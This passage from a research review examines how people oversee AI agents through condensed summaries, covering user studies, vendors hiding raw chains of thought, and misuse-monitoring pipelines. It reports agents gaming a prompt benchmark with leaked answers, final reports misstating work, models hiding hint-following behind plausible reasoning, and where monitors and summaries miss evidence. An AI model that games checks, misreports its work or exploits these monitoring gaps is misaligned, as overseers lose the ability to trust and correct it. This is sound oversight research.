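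The two reasoning models showed the opposite pattern. They mentioned hints more often, so a monitor looking for hints could catch them more easily. In one case, the model correctly derived option D, then wrote that the professor had said C and chose C. But in their longer reasoning, the models often worked the hint into a coherent account of the picture, and a monitor that didn't know about the hint tended to accept this as visual reasoning.

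This second situation is closer to ordinary oversight, because overseers rarely know in advance which sentence might have misled an agent. But the result covers only four models and one type of maths problem. The main monitor, Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, was fairly small, but GPT-5.4-mini scored about the same in a limited check, so a somewhat better monitor may not solve the problem.

Putting the hint inside the image usually made little difference. The exception was the debugging line, which affected the models too little as text to test reliably but influenced most of them when it appeared in the image. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues think subtle hints may have more effect in an image. Computer-use agents constantly read text on screens, so a summary such as "the agent relied on the image" is too vague. It should specify whether the agent relied on a button, a chart or a sentence that someone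 else had put on the page.

The study also tracked when 18 models settled on an answer. Many did so before they wrote anything or within the first few steps, and later steps mostly reinforced the choice. But reasoning still changed some answers. On the image-only problems, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking corrected 162 of 328 answers that were initially wrong and abandoned 16 of 108 that were initially right. A summariser that can compare answers at different points could report whether a model changed its answer, which the final explanation may not make clear.

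### A clear sketch that changes nothing

In December 2025, Kim and colleagues, whose system builds a picture in stages, proposed two conditions that image generation should meet for people to monitor it usefully. The first is readability, which means each step adds one distinct thing, so someone can tell what the step did by looking at the picture. The second is causal relevance, which means each step's effect lasts through to the final picture.

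The researchers' own system did well on both. A judge model checked for a requested colour before and after the step that should add it, and the score rose from 13.1 to 88.7 out of 100. For texture, it rose from 8.7 to 74.7. To test causal relevance, the researchers changed the colour requested at one step. The new colour scored 1.4 in the original sequence, 85.3 right after the changed step and 89.5 in the final picture.

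Lasting effects are easier to achieve here than in most visual reasoning, because each picture is the starting point for the next and the last picture is the product. When the model instead produces a written answer, that answer may not depend on what it drew.

Suppose a model receives a warehouse floor plan and has to choose a route for a delivery robot. It draws a sketch with aisle 3 closed, aisle 4 open and a green line along aisle 4, then answers, "Use aisle 4." The sketch is readable because anyone can see the recommended route.

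To test whether the sketch affects the model's answer, a researcher replaces it with an equally clear one in which aisle 4 is blocked and the green line follows aisle 5. The model answers 50 times with each version, choosing aisle 4 in 46 runs with the original sketch and 45 with the altered one. The difference is 2 percentage points, with a rough 95% confidence interval from −9 to 13, so the sketch may have a small effect but doesn't determine the answer.

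The model may have sensibly ignored the altered sketch because it compared the sketch with the floor plan and noticed the mistake. To rule this out, the researcher could check whether the new reasoning mentions a conflict between the two, or repeat the test without the floor plan. The repeat could mislead, though, because a model with no other information may rely on a sketch it would normally ignore.

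A sketch can meet both conditions and still be wrong. If the floor plan shows aisle 4 as closed, a clear and influential drawing that shows it open will send the robot into a barrier. The overseer therefore also needs to compare the sketch with the plan, much as Uppaal and colleagues compare written observations with an image.

A summariser with only the original trace might write, "The model mapped the warehouse, found that aisle 4 was clear and therefore chose it." The word "therefore" implies a cause that the test doesn't support. "The model drew aisle 4 as open and recommended it" is safer and just as short. If someone has run the test, the summary could add that blocking aisle 4 in the sketch barely changed the recommendation.

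These five studies measure the descriptions, crops and pictures that a summary of visual reasoning would draw on, but none tests such summaries for oversight. They do not measure how often a summariser would present an irrelevant sketch as the reason for an answer, or whether an overseer would notice.

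## Studies of people who oversee AI from summaries

A condensed record can help people find information faster, understand an AI system better or make better decisions about it. Researchers have measured all three, and a gain in one doesn't guarantee a gain in the others. In the postage example, a good summary might lead an overseer to step 23 within a minute and show clearly that the agent changed the expected price. The overseer could still wrongly assume that postage had become cheaper and approve the code.

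### Finding facts in a trace

In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested an interface of the same name that visually separates an agent's reasoning from its tool calls, charts how the agent spent its time and previews the files it produced. Eight people used AgentGUI for one trace and the Hermes Dashboard, an existing viewer, for another. They answered 14 or 15 questions about each trace, covering what the agent did and produced and how long each activity took. The traces came from runs of 19 to 40 minutes in which an agent trained an image classifier or improved a prompt for medical questions.

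Participants took an average of 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 seconds with the dashboard, a 38% reduction (p = 0.023). They answered 93% of questions correctly with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard (p = 0.031). One participant's 50% score on the dashboard accounts for part of that difference, since the other seven averaged about 84%. Participants reported less mental demand, effort and frustration with AgentGUI.

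Both interfaces contained the same information, so the study tests layout rather than summarising. The time savings were largest for questions about output files (74 seconds) and how long activities took (59 seconds). AgentGUI charts the agent's time, whereas dashboard users had to work out durations from message timestamps.

The participants also knew what to look for, and the quiz told them where to find it. Overseers often have neither advantage. In one trace, the agent broke its instructions by writing the answers to practice questions into the prompt. The prompt then scored 100% on the practice questions and 42% on the test. An overseer would need to notice this without a question pointing to it. Zhao and colleagues don't report how many participants noticed it unprompted.

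### Understanding a chain of thought

In *ReTrace*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing summaries. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro divide chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1 into up to four phases: defining the problem, finding a first solution, checking it and giving the final answer. Gemini also wrote short summaries of each phase and its parts, and readers could click from a summary to the original text.

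Eighteen people, 11 of them from computer science or engineering, each reviewed three traces. They saw one as raw text, one as a set of expanding blocks and one as a timeline. Both visual versions included the summaries.

| Measure | Raw text | Blocks | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of participants' account of the model's strategy (median, 0 to 2) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Error in estimating how much of the reasoning was checking (median, percentage points) | 14.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
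| Participants who found where the model became confident | 11 of 18 | 13 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
| Perceived workload (median, lower is better) | 20.5 | 12.5 | 15.0 |
| Participants who judged the model's answer correctly | 17 of 18 | 17 of 18 | 16 of 18 |

The visual versions improved some kinds of comprehension and reduced perceived workload, although only the blocks reduced workload by a statistically significant amount. Participants were not significantly faster. They were much better at estimating how much of the reasoning was checking, but this improvement is less impressive because both visual versions displayed that number.

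The study had almost no chance of detecting better decisions, because participants who saw the raw text already judged 17 of 18 answers correctly. They could also check some answers without reading any reasoning. For example, one of the three problems was to work out how many clips Natalia sold if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May.

An example in the paper also shows how a label can distort a trace. DeepSeek-R1 calculates that a girl needs another $5 for a wallet, then repeats the sum and gets $5 again. Gemini labels the repetition "Correction", although there was no mistake. Felder and colleagues acknowledge that the summarising model can misinterpret the trace, which is one reason they link every group to the original steps. But they did not test whether participants would catch a wrong label.

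### Deciding whether an agent's answer is right

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* provides the clearest evidence that the speed and correctness of people's decisions do not always improve together. It describes three studies of 12 people each. All three used Magentic-UI, a system in which an agent operates a web browser and displays its plan, actions, screenshots and summaries of groups of actions.

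In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and reviewed its work. Of 31 attempts at three set tasks, 16 ended with a wrong result. The hardest task was to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts at it failed. In another task, a participant ordered a pizza with two side dishes. The participant believed the log, which showed that the agent had added three items to the cart, but the cart in the browser held only two.

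Most participants wanted to leave the agent running while they did something else. They liked having summaries and screenshots to return to, but many found the full display repetitive and hard to follow.

The researchers then tested three shorter displays by asking participants to judge whether the agent's answer to a finished task was correct. Participants found the most errors with a display built around a specification of the task, fewer with one built around citations, and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's process. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process.

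This is a particular danger for summaries of agents' work. "The agent found the failing test, made a change and ran all the tests again" describes a reasonable process, but it also describes the postage run, so an overseer needs to know what the change was. But participants also felt lost when a display showed results without indicating how the agent had reached them.

For the final study, the researchers built an interface that shows the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They report its effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. Participants found errors faster with the new interface (g = −0.65), but their accuracy hardly changed (g = 0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (g = 0.85). An organisation that measured only review time would have missed these last two results. The study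 had twelve participants, too few to rule out a moderate improvement in accuracy.

### Choosing between agents from selected clips

HIGHLIGHTS, the method that picks clips from moments when a game-playing agent's choice matters most, had already helped people choose the better of two agents. Huber, Weitz and colleagues, in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, tested whether people would do even better if the clips included saliency maps, which highlight the parts of each image that most influenced the agent's decision.

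The researchers trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards. One received the game's normal rewards, one was rewarded only for eating power pellets, and one received an extra penalty when a ghost caught it. The researchers also changed how they selected clips. They measured a state's importance by the gap in estimated value between the best and second-best actions, because the agents' estimates were unreliable for actions they rarely tried. With this measure, adding a quit option worth 0 would no longer change the ranking in the earlier example.

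In 2021 they reported results from 133 online participants in four groups. Each participant described the three agents' strategies and then, for each pair of agents, chose the one they would want to play on their behalf. A correct choice earned a bonus. The table shows the average share of correct choices, where guessing would give 50%.

| Clips shown | Without saliency maps | With saliency maps |
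|---|---|---|
| Random | 54% | 65% |
| Chosen by the diverse version of HIGHLIGHTS | 70% | 71% |

Without saliency maps, showing people well-chosen clips instead of random ones made a statistically significant difference. The maps added almost nothing to well-chosen clips. They may have helped with random clips, but that difference fell just short of significance. People who saw both well-chosen clips and maps also wrote somewhat better descriptions of the agents' strategies, though this difference was not statistically significant either.

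Most participants did not mention the maps when they explained their choices. One wrote that they didn't know whether to prefer an agent that looked around the board or one that focused on a small area. Huber and colleagues suggest that the maps were hard to follow in a moving video, and that viewers must also work out how the agent's attention affects its longer-term behaviour. Overseers may have the same difficulty with a summary that marks the part of a screenshot an agent used.

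A follow-up, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), replaced the maps with a breakdown of the agent's expected reward. The breakdown shows which parts of the reward, such as points for pellets or a penalty for being caught, influenced a decision. Two user studies found significant benefits from both the selected clips and the breakdown. People may find explanations based on goals easier to use than those based on pixels. For language-model agents, the nearest equivalent is probably a statement of the agent's goal, which is less reliable because it comes from the agent's own text.

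### Critiques written by a model

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to write short critiques of summaries. They wanted to help people find the flaws in a summary rather than improve the summary itself. Each summary covered one aspect of a passage of roughly 2,000 to 4,000 tokens. Paid labellers had to list as many flaws as they could, either alone or with up to eight of the model's critiques on screen. They could adopt a critique with one click and edit it.

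The labellers reviewed summaries written by the model, by people trying to write good ones, and by people who had deliberately included a flaw that was hard to spot. With the model's help, labellers found about 50% more flaws overall. They found at least one flaw in 78% of the model's own summaries, up from 54% without help, and the average rating they gave these summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. They spent only slightly longer, mainly because they wrote more critiques.

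The deliberately misleading summaries are the strongest test, because the people who wrote them knew what the flaw was. Labellers found the flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with help. The paper's standard errors give a rough 95% confidence interval of 4 to 32 percentage points for the improvement. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 73% of the unaided critiques and 71% of the aided ones to be valid, so labellers with help were not simply accepting more false alarms.

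Most of the model's critiques pointed out missing content, which it could find because it had the whole passage. A critic of a trace summary would also need the trace, or at least the relevant part.

Even with this help, labellers missed the planted flaw more than half the time, and many of the extra flaws they found were minor. They edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that models could recognise some flawed answers but not explain what was wrong with them. If so, a list of critiques may omit a problem that the model has in some sense detected.

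The 2022 model is obsolete and the passages were far shorter than agents' traces, but the approach has carried over to agents. The monitors in AgentMonBench, for example, work much like a critic. Zhao and colleagues include a "manager" model that checks an agent's work against a list of criteria and sends its findings back to the agent. One such check raised a small 4-billion-parameter agent's completion rate on a set of file tasks from 44% to 78%. Neither test measured whether the critiques helped people. Repeating the 2022 experiment with summaries of long agent runs, some with a decisive detail removed, would test this.

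### Whether orderly summaries make people overconfident

The higher confidence among Magentic-UI users who missed errors is concerning, but it doesn't prove that fluent writing was the cause. The new interface differed from the old one in several ways, and its explicit list of requirements may have reassured people more than its prose did. In one HIGHLIGHTS comparison, by contrast, participants made better choices without feeling more certain.

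In the ReTrace study, participants were about equally confident in their judgements of the answer whichever version they saw. Some said the model's hesitations and repeated checks made them doubt it. Most said they trusted the answer more once they understood how the model reached it. A summary that removes the hesitation but keeps a clear line of argument could therefore increase trust in both groups, whether or not the answer is right.

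An experiment could test the effect of fluency directly by giving some people a polished summary and others a clumsy one, with the same facts in both and the same decisive detail missing. If both groups approved the work equally often but those who read the polished version were more confident, the writing would be the cause of their extra confidence.

### Whether people open the evidence

None of these studies reports how often people opened a link from a summary to the original record, but some evidence suggests they would do so selectively. In early interviews for ReTrace, all four experts started with the overview and looked at details only where they saw a need. One said they would usually read the summaries and leave the smaller boxes closed.

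Huber and colleagues checked whether people played the clips. They excluded 11 of their 133 participants from the choice between agents for not watching enough, even though the clips were the main evidence and correct answers earned money. The neglected saliency maps suggest that people can also open evidence without using it.

Professional developers also seem to check only some of the evidence. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) cites interviews with 17 developers who described their oversight of coding agents as spot checks and rules of thumb rather than full review. It also cites a study of four software engineers whose attention declined as a task went on.

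Their own study examines what such developers would miss if they relied on the agent's final report. Across 5,851 real coding sessions, these reports mentioned only about one action in eleven. Many of the omitted actions were probably routine, such as opening files, so most omissions may be harmless. But the reports covered no more of the work in sessions where the user later had to correct the agent, so a developer could not use thin coverage as a warning sign. When an agent departed further from its original plan, its report tended to resemble the plan more than the work it had done.

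Having a model check the links instead of a person may not solve the problem. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a model to decide whether the logs supported claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model had accepted 66 of these claims, but the human check supported only 29 of them. A developer who saw a tick beside each accepted claim would have had less reason to open the log, even though more than half of the ticks would have been wrong.

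## Reasoning summaries that AI companies show to outsiders

An overseer needs the raw chain of thought to check a summary against it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not show the raw chain of thought of their leading models to customers or to outside researchers who use the same services. These users get either a summary or no account of the reasoning.

### What each company returns

OpenAI does not give developers access to raw reasoning tokens, according to *Reasoning models*, its developer guide as of June 2026. Developers can get a summary only by requesting one. Some models offer a concise summary and others a detailed one. OpenAI may require organisations to verify their identity before using summaries from the latest models. The guide does not name the model that writes the summaries.

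OpenAI does report how many reasoning tokens a model used. In one sample response in the guide, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning tokens, so 86% of the output the developer pays for is hidden.

Anthropic's policy is similar, but its documentation is clearer about which model writes the summary. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, as of November 2026, a separate model writes it, and the model doing the task never receives it. No setting returns the raw chain of thought. On newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, even the summary is off by default, and its field is empty.

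The developer's computer receives the full reasoning in encrypted form. The developer's software sends it back with the next request so that Claude can continue from its earlier reasoning. Anthropic sometimes also withholds part of the reasoning for safety and marks the gap with a separate type of encrypted block. A developer who asks Claude to write out its internal reasoning in the answer may get a refusal.

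Some recent Claude models also write progress updates between tool calls for the person watching the agent. The developer receives even these only as summaries, usually a sentence or two long. If the developer has also requested summaries of the reasoning, the two kinds look the same. An overseer then can't tell whether a sentence summarizes Claude's reasoning or an update it wrote for an audience, which is a good reason to trust such sentences less.

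*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google, like OpenAI and Anthropic, has stopped returning reasoning in plain text and sends an encrypted block instead. Guan and colleagues had already excluded recent Gemini models from their tests because Google withheld readable reasoning. Both accounts come from outside Google, so they are weaker evidence of its current settings than the documentation that OpenAI and Anthropic publish about their own.

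Readers can easily mistake a displayed summary for the model's own words, because the samples in both companies' guides use the first person. In OpenAI's sample, the question is what the capital of France is, and the summary describes considering a hint of the city's charm before settling on a direct answer. Only the raw text could show whether the model really considered this or the summariser added it to fill out a very short piece of reasoning.

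### From o1 to empty fields

OpenAI began hiding raw reasoning in September 2024 with o1, its first reasoning model. Simon Willison noted at the time in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* that ChatGPT showed some details of o1's chain of thought but not the raw tokens.

Anthropic was more open at first. In June 2025, its *Extended thinking* reported that Claude Sonnet 3.7 still returned its full thinking, while the Claude 4 models returned summaries. The first few lines of those summaries were more detailed than the rest, which helped developers improve their prompts. Claude Mythos Preview dropped this detailed opening. By April 2026, according to Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking*, it also returned no readable thinking unless the developer asked for a summary. Anthropic has kept that default for the Claude 5 models.

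Raw reasoning is still available from open-weight models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* asks services that host the model to return its raw reasoning unless a developer opts out. It adds that the models OpenAI hosts itself will not offer this "for the time being".

Outside researchers can study raw reasoning in detail only in models whose full chains of thought they can access. When OpenAI compared the monitorability of its own models with that of others in 2025, it chose outside models with accessible chains of thought: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small DeepSeek model. Findings from such models may not apply to the strongest commercial models, which overseers have most reason to worry about.

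### The stated reasons and the objections

When OpenAI released o1, it hid the model's raw reasoning for reasons that included competition, user experience and the chance to monitor reasoning that nobody had trained to look acceptable. OpenAI and Anthropic have since also cited safety.

A rival can cheaply acquire some of a model's abilities by training its own model on that model's reasoning. Willison took this to be what OpenAI meant when it cited competitive advantage as a reason to hide its models' reasoning. As a developer, he objected that he could no longer see key details of how a model had handled a complicated prompt. A stronger objection for oversight is that competition is a reason to withhold the reasoning from rivals, but not from an independent evaluator under contract. OpenAI has already let outside evaluators examine internal code under strict conditions.

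One argument for hiding raw reasoning is user experience, because the reasoning is long and repetitive and few customers want to read it. Anthropic also says that the answer starts to appear sooner when the summary is left out. These are fair reasons to hide the reasoning by default, but not to withhold it from customers who want it.

**Safety.** OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as the reason users see only summaries of reasoning, and Anthropic cites preventing misuse. One plausible concern is that a model may work through the details of a dangerous procedure before refusing. A company could address this by withholding only the dangerous passages, as Anthropic's redacted blocks already do. That would be harder than hiding everything, because the filter would sometimes fail.

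If customers could read a model's raw reasoning, the company would have a reason to train the model to reason politely and omit embarrassing content. The model might then learn to leave out the information a monitor needs. A separate summariser lets the company show customers a tidy summary without pressure to make the reasoning itself look good.

For oversight, this is the best of the four reasons. It holds only if the company avoids training the reasoning to look acceptable, which customers can't verify from summaries. Hiding the text also did not prevent monitorability from falling with GPT-6 Astra, although it might have fallen further if the text had been shown.

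The companies acknowledge at least part of the problem. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that technical and commercial pressures could end the opportunity to monitor models' reasoning. It recommends that developers measure monitorability and consider it when deciding whether to release a model. Outsiders who see only the summaries could not repeat those measurements.

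### A guess that the summary leaves out

Suppose an evaluator gives a model the pressure readings from a cooling system and asks which of four valves is leaking. The raw reasoning, which the evaluator can't see, is:

> Valve 2 is usually the answer in questions like this, so I'll say valve 2. Now I need a reason. The pressure drops from 6.1 to 4.8 bar across it, which fits a leak. I haven't looked at valve 3, but this will do.

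The displayed summary is:

> The pressure drops from 6.1 to 4.8 bar across valve 2, which fits a leak there. The answer is valve 2.

The summary is accurate but leaves out the guess and the unchecked valve, either of which would lower the evaluator's opinion of the answer.

| What the evaluator wants to know | From the summary and the readings | From the raw reasoning as well |
|---|---|---|
| Does the pressure at valve 2 fit a leak? | Yes | Yes |
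| Did the model examine valve 3? | Unknown | It wrote that it had not |
| Did it choose an answer before it had a reason? | Unknown | Yes, according to its own text |
| Did the readings influence the answer? | Unknown | Probably not, but the text can't prove it |

The last row would be uncertain even with full access, because a chain of thought may not reflect the computation behind the answer.

A displayed summary that does mention a guess is fairly good evidence of one, since a summariser has little reason to make it up. Silence is much weaker evidence. Suppose the model guesses in 30% of its answers, and the summaries mention the guess in a fifth of those cases and never mention one falsely. Of the answers whose summaries mention no guess, the share that are guesses is:

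(0.30 × 0.80) ÷ (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70) ≈ 0.26

Reading the summary and finding nothing wrong has lowered the evaluator's estimate only from 30% to 26%.

Counting across many answers does not help. The evaluator would find 60 mentions of guessing in 1,000 answers and might report that the model guesses 6% of the time. If the company then switched to a summariser that mentions guesses half as often, the figure would fall to 3%, and the model would seem to have improved even though it had not changed. The switch could easily go unnoticed. In 2025, Anthropic warned developers that the way it summarises reasoning could change.

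The timing of a summary may also affect its content. Anthropic says that summarising adds very little delay and that developers can display the summary as it arrives. If the summariser starts writing before Claude has finished thinking, it has to process each passage without the ones that follow, as in a running summary. At that point, a remark such as "I'll say valve 2" might look like a harmless first idea.

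The evaluator can learn more by testing the model's behaviour. For example, they could change the readings so that they clearly show valve 3 leaking, then ask again. If the model still answers "valve 2" in most attempts, its answer does not depend on the readings, however sensible the summaries sound. The evaluator can run this test without seeing the reasoning, but would only think to do so if they already suspected that the model was guessing.

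### How well displayed summaries match the reasoning

Panfilov and colleagues found the hidden reasoning qualitatively more detailed than the displayed summaries, but they cannot guarantee that the text they examined exactly matches the hidden reasoning. Any summary has less detail than its source, so the finding does not show that these summaries left out anything decisive.

The companies can measure this much more easily than outsiders because they have both the full reasoning and the summary. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas of Claude's thinking, but it gives no error rate with that claim. The monitorability tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) give the monitor the same three inputs that Guan and colleagues used. None of them is the displayed summary, so the results don't show how well a monitor would do with what customers receive.

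The gap matters because OpenAI's own monitors read the chain of thought. If a monitor inside the company catches a type of sabotage in 90% of runs, a customer who runs the same monitor on the displayed summaries might catch it nearly as often or almost never.

### Missing summaries

The system card includes one measurement of displayed summaries, which UK AISI made during its own tests of Astra. OpenAI's service often failed to return a summary, and up to 80% of summaries were missing on long simulated cyber tasks.

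At that rate, a run with 60 passages of reasoning would come with only 12 summaries. If three of the passages contained evidence of a violation and summaries went missing at random, the chance of receiving a summary of at least one of the three would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, and that summary might still leave the evidence out.

UK AISI cautioned that the problem, if it continued after release, could undermine monitoring based on summarised reasoning. The institute intended to use such monitoring in its own cyber evaluations.

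Developers had complained of the same fault with earlier models. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, someone who appears to work for the company called the missing summaries "known and expected" under certain conditions, particularly when the model has tools. The same person said OpenAI had improved the process for GPT-5 models and planned to do the same for o3. Agents depend on tools, so summaries were especially likely to be missing from the runs that most need oversight.

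A missing summary is easy to misinterpret, especially with Astra, which sometimes acts without writing any chain of thought. The overseer can check the number of reasoning tokens. If it is zero, there was nothing to summarise, but if it is 2,000, the model wrote something that the overseer can't read. A monitoring program should record these as different results and treat neither as a clean run.

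### Access for official and independent evaluators

For some of its work on Astra, UK AISI could examine raw reasoning as well as summaries. It found that Astra's reasoning is more compressed than that of GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. People can generally understand the text, but it contains more unclear phrases. The institute expected some of these to make sense with more context. It had tested only single exchanges, and it had seen early signs that Astra's reasoning may become less legible later in a task with many steps.

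An evaluator who saw only the displayed summaries could not have found this. A summariser turns an unclear phrase into a clear sentence or leaves it out, so the summaries could stay readable while the reasoning behind them became harder to follow.

The same is true of tests of how well a model controls its chain of thought. OpenAI's version of the test includes instructions such as writing only in lowercase letters. A summary has its own capitalization, so it doesn't show whether the model followed that instruction in its reasoning. UK AISI found that Astra followed such constraints in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

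Other useful tests need only the model's answers, provided the evaluator can be sure that it wrote no chain of thought. UK AISI measured the length of maths competition problem that each model could solve half the time without a chain of thought. The result was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, though Astra's training data may have included some of the problems.

Developers can attach conditions that make access to raw reasoning less useful. OpenAI, for example, temporarily asked UK AISI to process Astra's full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models. The institute objected because those models might share Astra's blind spots. If OpenAI was concerned about the text passing through a competitor's servers, the institute could have run an open-weight monitor on its own computers.

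Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, OpenAI gave a different kind of access to two independent evaluators, the AI safety non-profits METR and Redwood Research. Each sent one researcher to work inside the company, according to *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The researchers could consult internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the researchers used company devices that never left the building. The article does not mention whether they could read raw reasoning.

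OpenAI received the evaluators' full 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI had the right to remove sensitive information from that summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it removed. Both organisations said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent. Companies legitimately worry that visiting evaluators could carry secrets to rivals, but under these terms the public depends on a summary that the company under review can edit.

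Regulators would face the same difficulty. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists chain-of-thought monitorability among 20 mechanisms for governing AI systems in use, and rates separately whether the technology exists and whether it would withstand someone trying to defeat it. That distinction is useful for displayed summaries. The technology is already in commercial use, but the company controls the raw text, the summariser and the terms on which anyone may compare them.

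Redwood Research has proposed that companies run stress tests of whether their models can learn to reason in ways their chains of thought do not reflect, and give outside experts the unredacted results. The experts could then check a company's conclusions without the company showing raw reasoning to every customer. Unless the experts could also help design the tests, they would have to rely on the company to make them hard enough to expose a problem.

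## Summaries in live monitoring and in investigations

Even people with access to the raw record usually work from a condensed version, because the full record is too long to read. Anthropic has used summaries to look for misuse in its customers' traffic, UK AISI has built a tool for understanding one very long run, and METR has used AI agents to reconstruct an incident that involved hundreds of other agents.

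### Harm that no single interaction shows

In October 2024, Anthropic released a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. The company expected some misuse, such as spam and fraud, and used classifiers to check each interaction for known kinds of harm. In February 2025, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues explained in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* why classifiers weren't enough. A classifier reduces an interaction to a score, so it is poor at finding harms that nobody listed and harms that appear only across many interactions. Staff couldn't read the rest of the traffic, partly because of its volume and partly because of customers' privacy.

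Their example is a click farm, an operation that produces fake clicks to defraud advertising systems. A single request for Claude to click a button on a website looks the same whether the user is testing the site or running a click farm. Hundreds of such requests from one account suggest a click farm.

Anthropic's system therefore uses two levels of hierarchical summarisation:

1. Claude summarises each interaction, meaning the full input and Claude's response to it. This can be hundreds of thousands of tokens of mixed text and images, and the summary is a few hundred tokens of text. It has a set structure that covers what the user wanted, what happened in the real world, and details such as the language used.
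2. The system collects these summaries, usually for one account, and Claude condenses them into a usage report. The report breaks down the types of use, analyses possible harms and cites representative interactions.
3. Claude also assigns a harm class, using written tiers of harm with examples of each.
4. Staff use the class to decide which accounts to review. They can open the cited interactions, and they can warn or ban the user.

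Suppose an account has 400 interactions of 100,000 tokens each. No model of the time could process 40 million tokens at once, but 400 summaries of 300 tokens come to only 120,000, which fit in a single context window. The second-level summary can then show that most of the 400 interactions are requests to click on the same advertisements.

The summariser's instructions describe potential harms, but also tell it to flag openly harmful use that they don't describe. It did this at least once, for attempts to buy explosive precursors and components. This suggests that summaries can report harms nobody thought to ask about. But buying explosives is an obvious harm, and the example doesn't show how often the system catches unlisted ones. To count the misses, someone would have to read the original traffic behind summaries that looked harmless.

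Anthropic doesn't publish the exact instructions, because a user who knew them could more easily write text that misleads the summariser. This precaution is sensible when the person being monitored supplies much of the text, but it also keeps outsiders from knowing what the instructions encourage the summariser to leave out.

### What Anthropic's staff ratings measured

Members of the company's Safeguards team compared summaries with the original interactions. Some came from real customers and others from red-teaming, in which staff deliberately try to misuse the system. They judged separately whether each summary was accurate and whether it was complete, choosing from "Yes", "Mostly", "Partially" or "No".

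Raters found 96% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries accurate enough to judge harm and 98% complete enough. Both figures include ratings of "Mostly", which allows minor deficiencies. A rater might well have given "Mostly" to "the agent fixed the tests" in the postage example, since most of that sentence is right.

These are still some of the most useful ratings available, because the raters could see the originals and had a real decision in mind. They are good evidence that a typical summary was usable. But the company was rating its own system, and outsiders can't repeat the exercise because the customer data is private. A pooled score can also stay high even if a summariser misses every rare but decisive detail, as the earlier calculation showed.

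Because of the remaining errors, the system is probably better at finding repeated abuse than a single serious act. If the ratings hold for all traffic, then in a report based on 300 interaction summaries, about 12 summaries will not be accurate enough and 6 will not be complete enough. The report would still easily reveal a click farm, because nearly 300 other summaries describe the same clicking. But it might miss a single attempt to buy explosives if that attempt falls in one of the six incomplete summaries.

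Usage reports were harder to rate because they contain inferences about a whole pattern of use. Staff tested them in the course of their work. A reviewer read the report first and, if it seemed to describe a violation, opened the cited interactions and a random sample of others from the same account. The random sample matters because the model chose the citations, which would naturally support its conclusions. Sumers and colleagues found the reports highly reliable.

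The procedure tests suspicious reports much better than reassuring ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 accounts are abusive, and the reports describe 15 of those and 3 innocent accounts as suspicious. Staff open those 18 records, confirm 15 violations and conclude that 83% of the alarms were right. They never open the records of the other five abusive accounts. Sumers and colleagues also measured recall, the share of harmful accounts that the system flags, by comparing its harm classes with the reviewers' judgements. If those judgements came only from this procedure, the five missed accounts would count as harmless and recall would look perfect. Including red-teamers' accounts can avoid this problem, because staff already know that they contain violations.

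The monitoring showed that Claude regularly refused prohibited requests. Apart from red-teaming, the worst behaviour it found was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. This is reassuring about common misuse, but worse behaviour could have occurred without appearing in the summaries.

Anthropic has since widened its monitoring. *Building safeguards for Claude* (August 2025) reports that Anthropic also uses hierarchical summarisation for potentially harmful cyber activity. It mentions automated influence operations as a type of abuse that may be visible only in aggregate, but gives no new ratings of the summaries. A year later, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced that Anthropic's offline monitoring, which examines activity after it has happened, now covered most other internal use of its frontier agents. Such monitoring doesn't have to involve summaries,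 since a model can also score full traces. The 2025 ratings apply to an old model and to customers' traffic, so they would be a weak basis for trusting summaries of what Anthropic's own agents do inside the company.

### How Transect lays out a run

Anthropic's reviewers look for patterns across many interactions, whereas someone who tests a frontier agent may have to understand a single enormous run. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, introduce an open-source tool for this purpose from UK AISI. They are concerned that people who question a model about a transcript make many small choices, such as which model to use and how to divide up the text. Each choice may be defensible, but together they can produce a finding that nobody else can reproduce. Transect records most of these choices and works through a run in five stages:

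1. **Ingest.** The software reads the log and numbers the agents' outputs in order. Each output is a turn.
2. **Select.** The evaluator chooses a task and one or more attempts at it.
3. **Scan.** Structural scanners, which are ordinary programs, extract recorded facts such as token use, messages from human operators and context compactions. Judged scanners use language models to label what the agent was doing.
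4. **Store.** The software puts the results into tables, which evaluators can use for other analyses.
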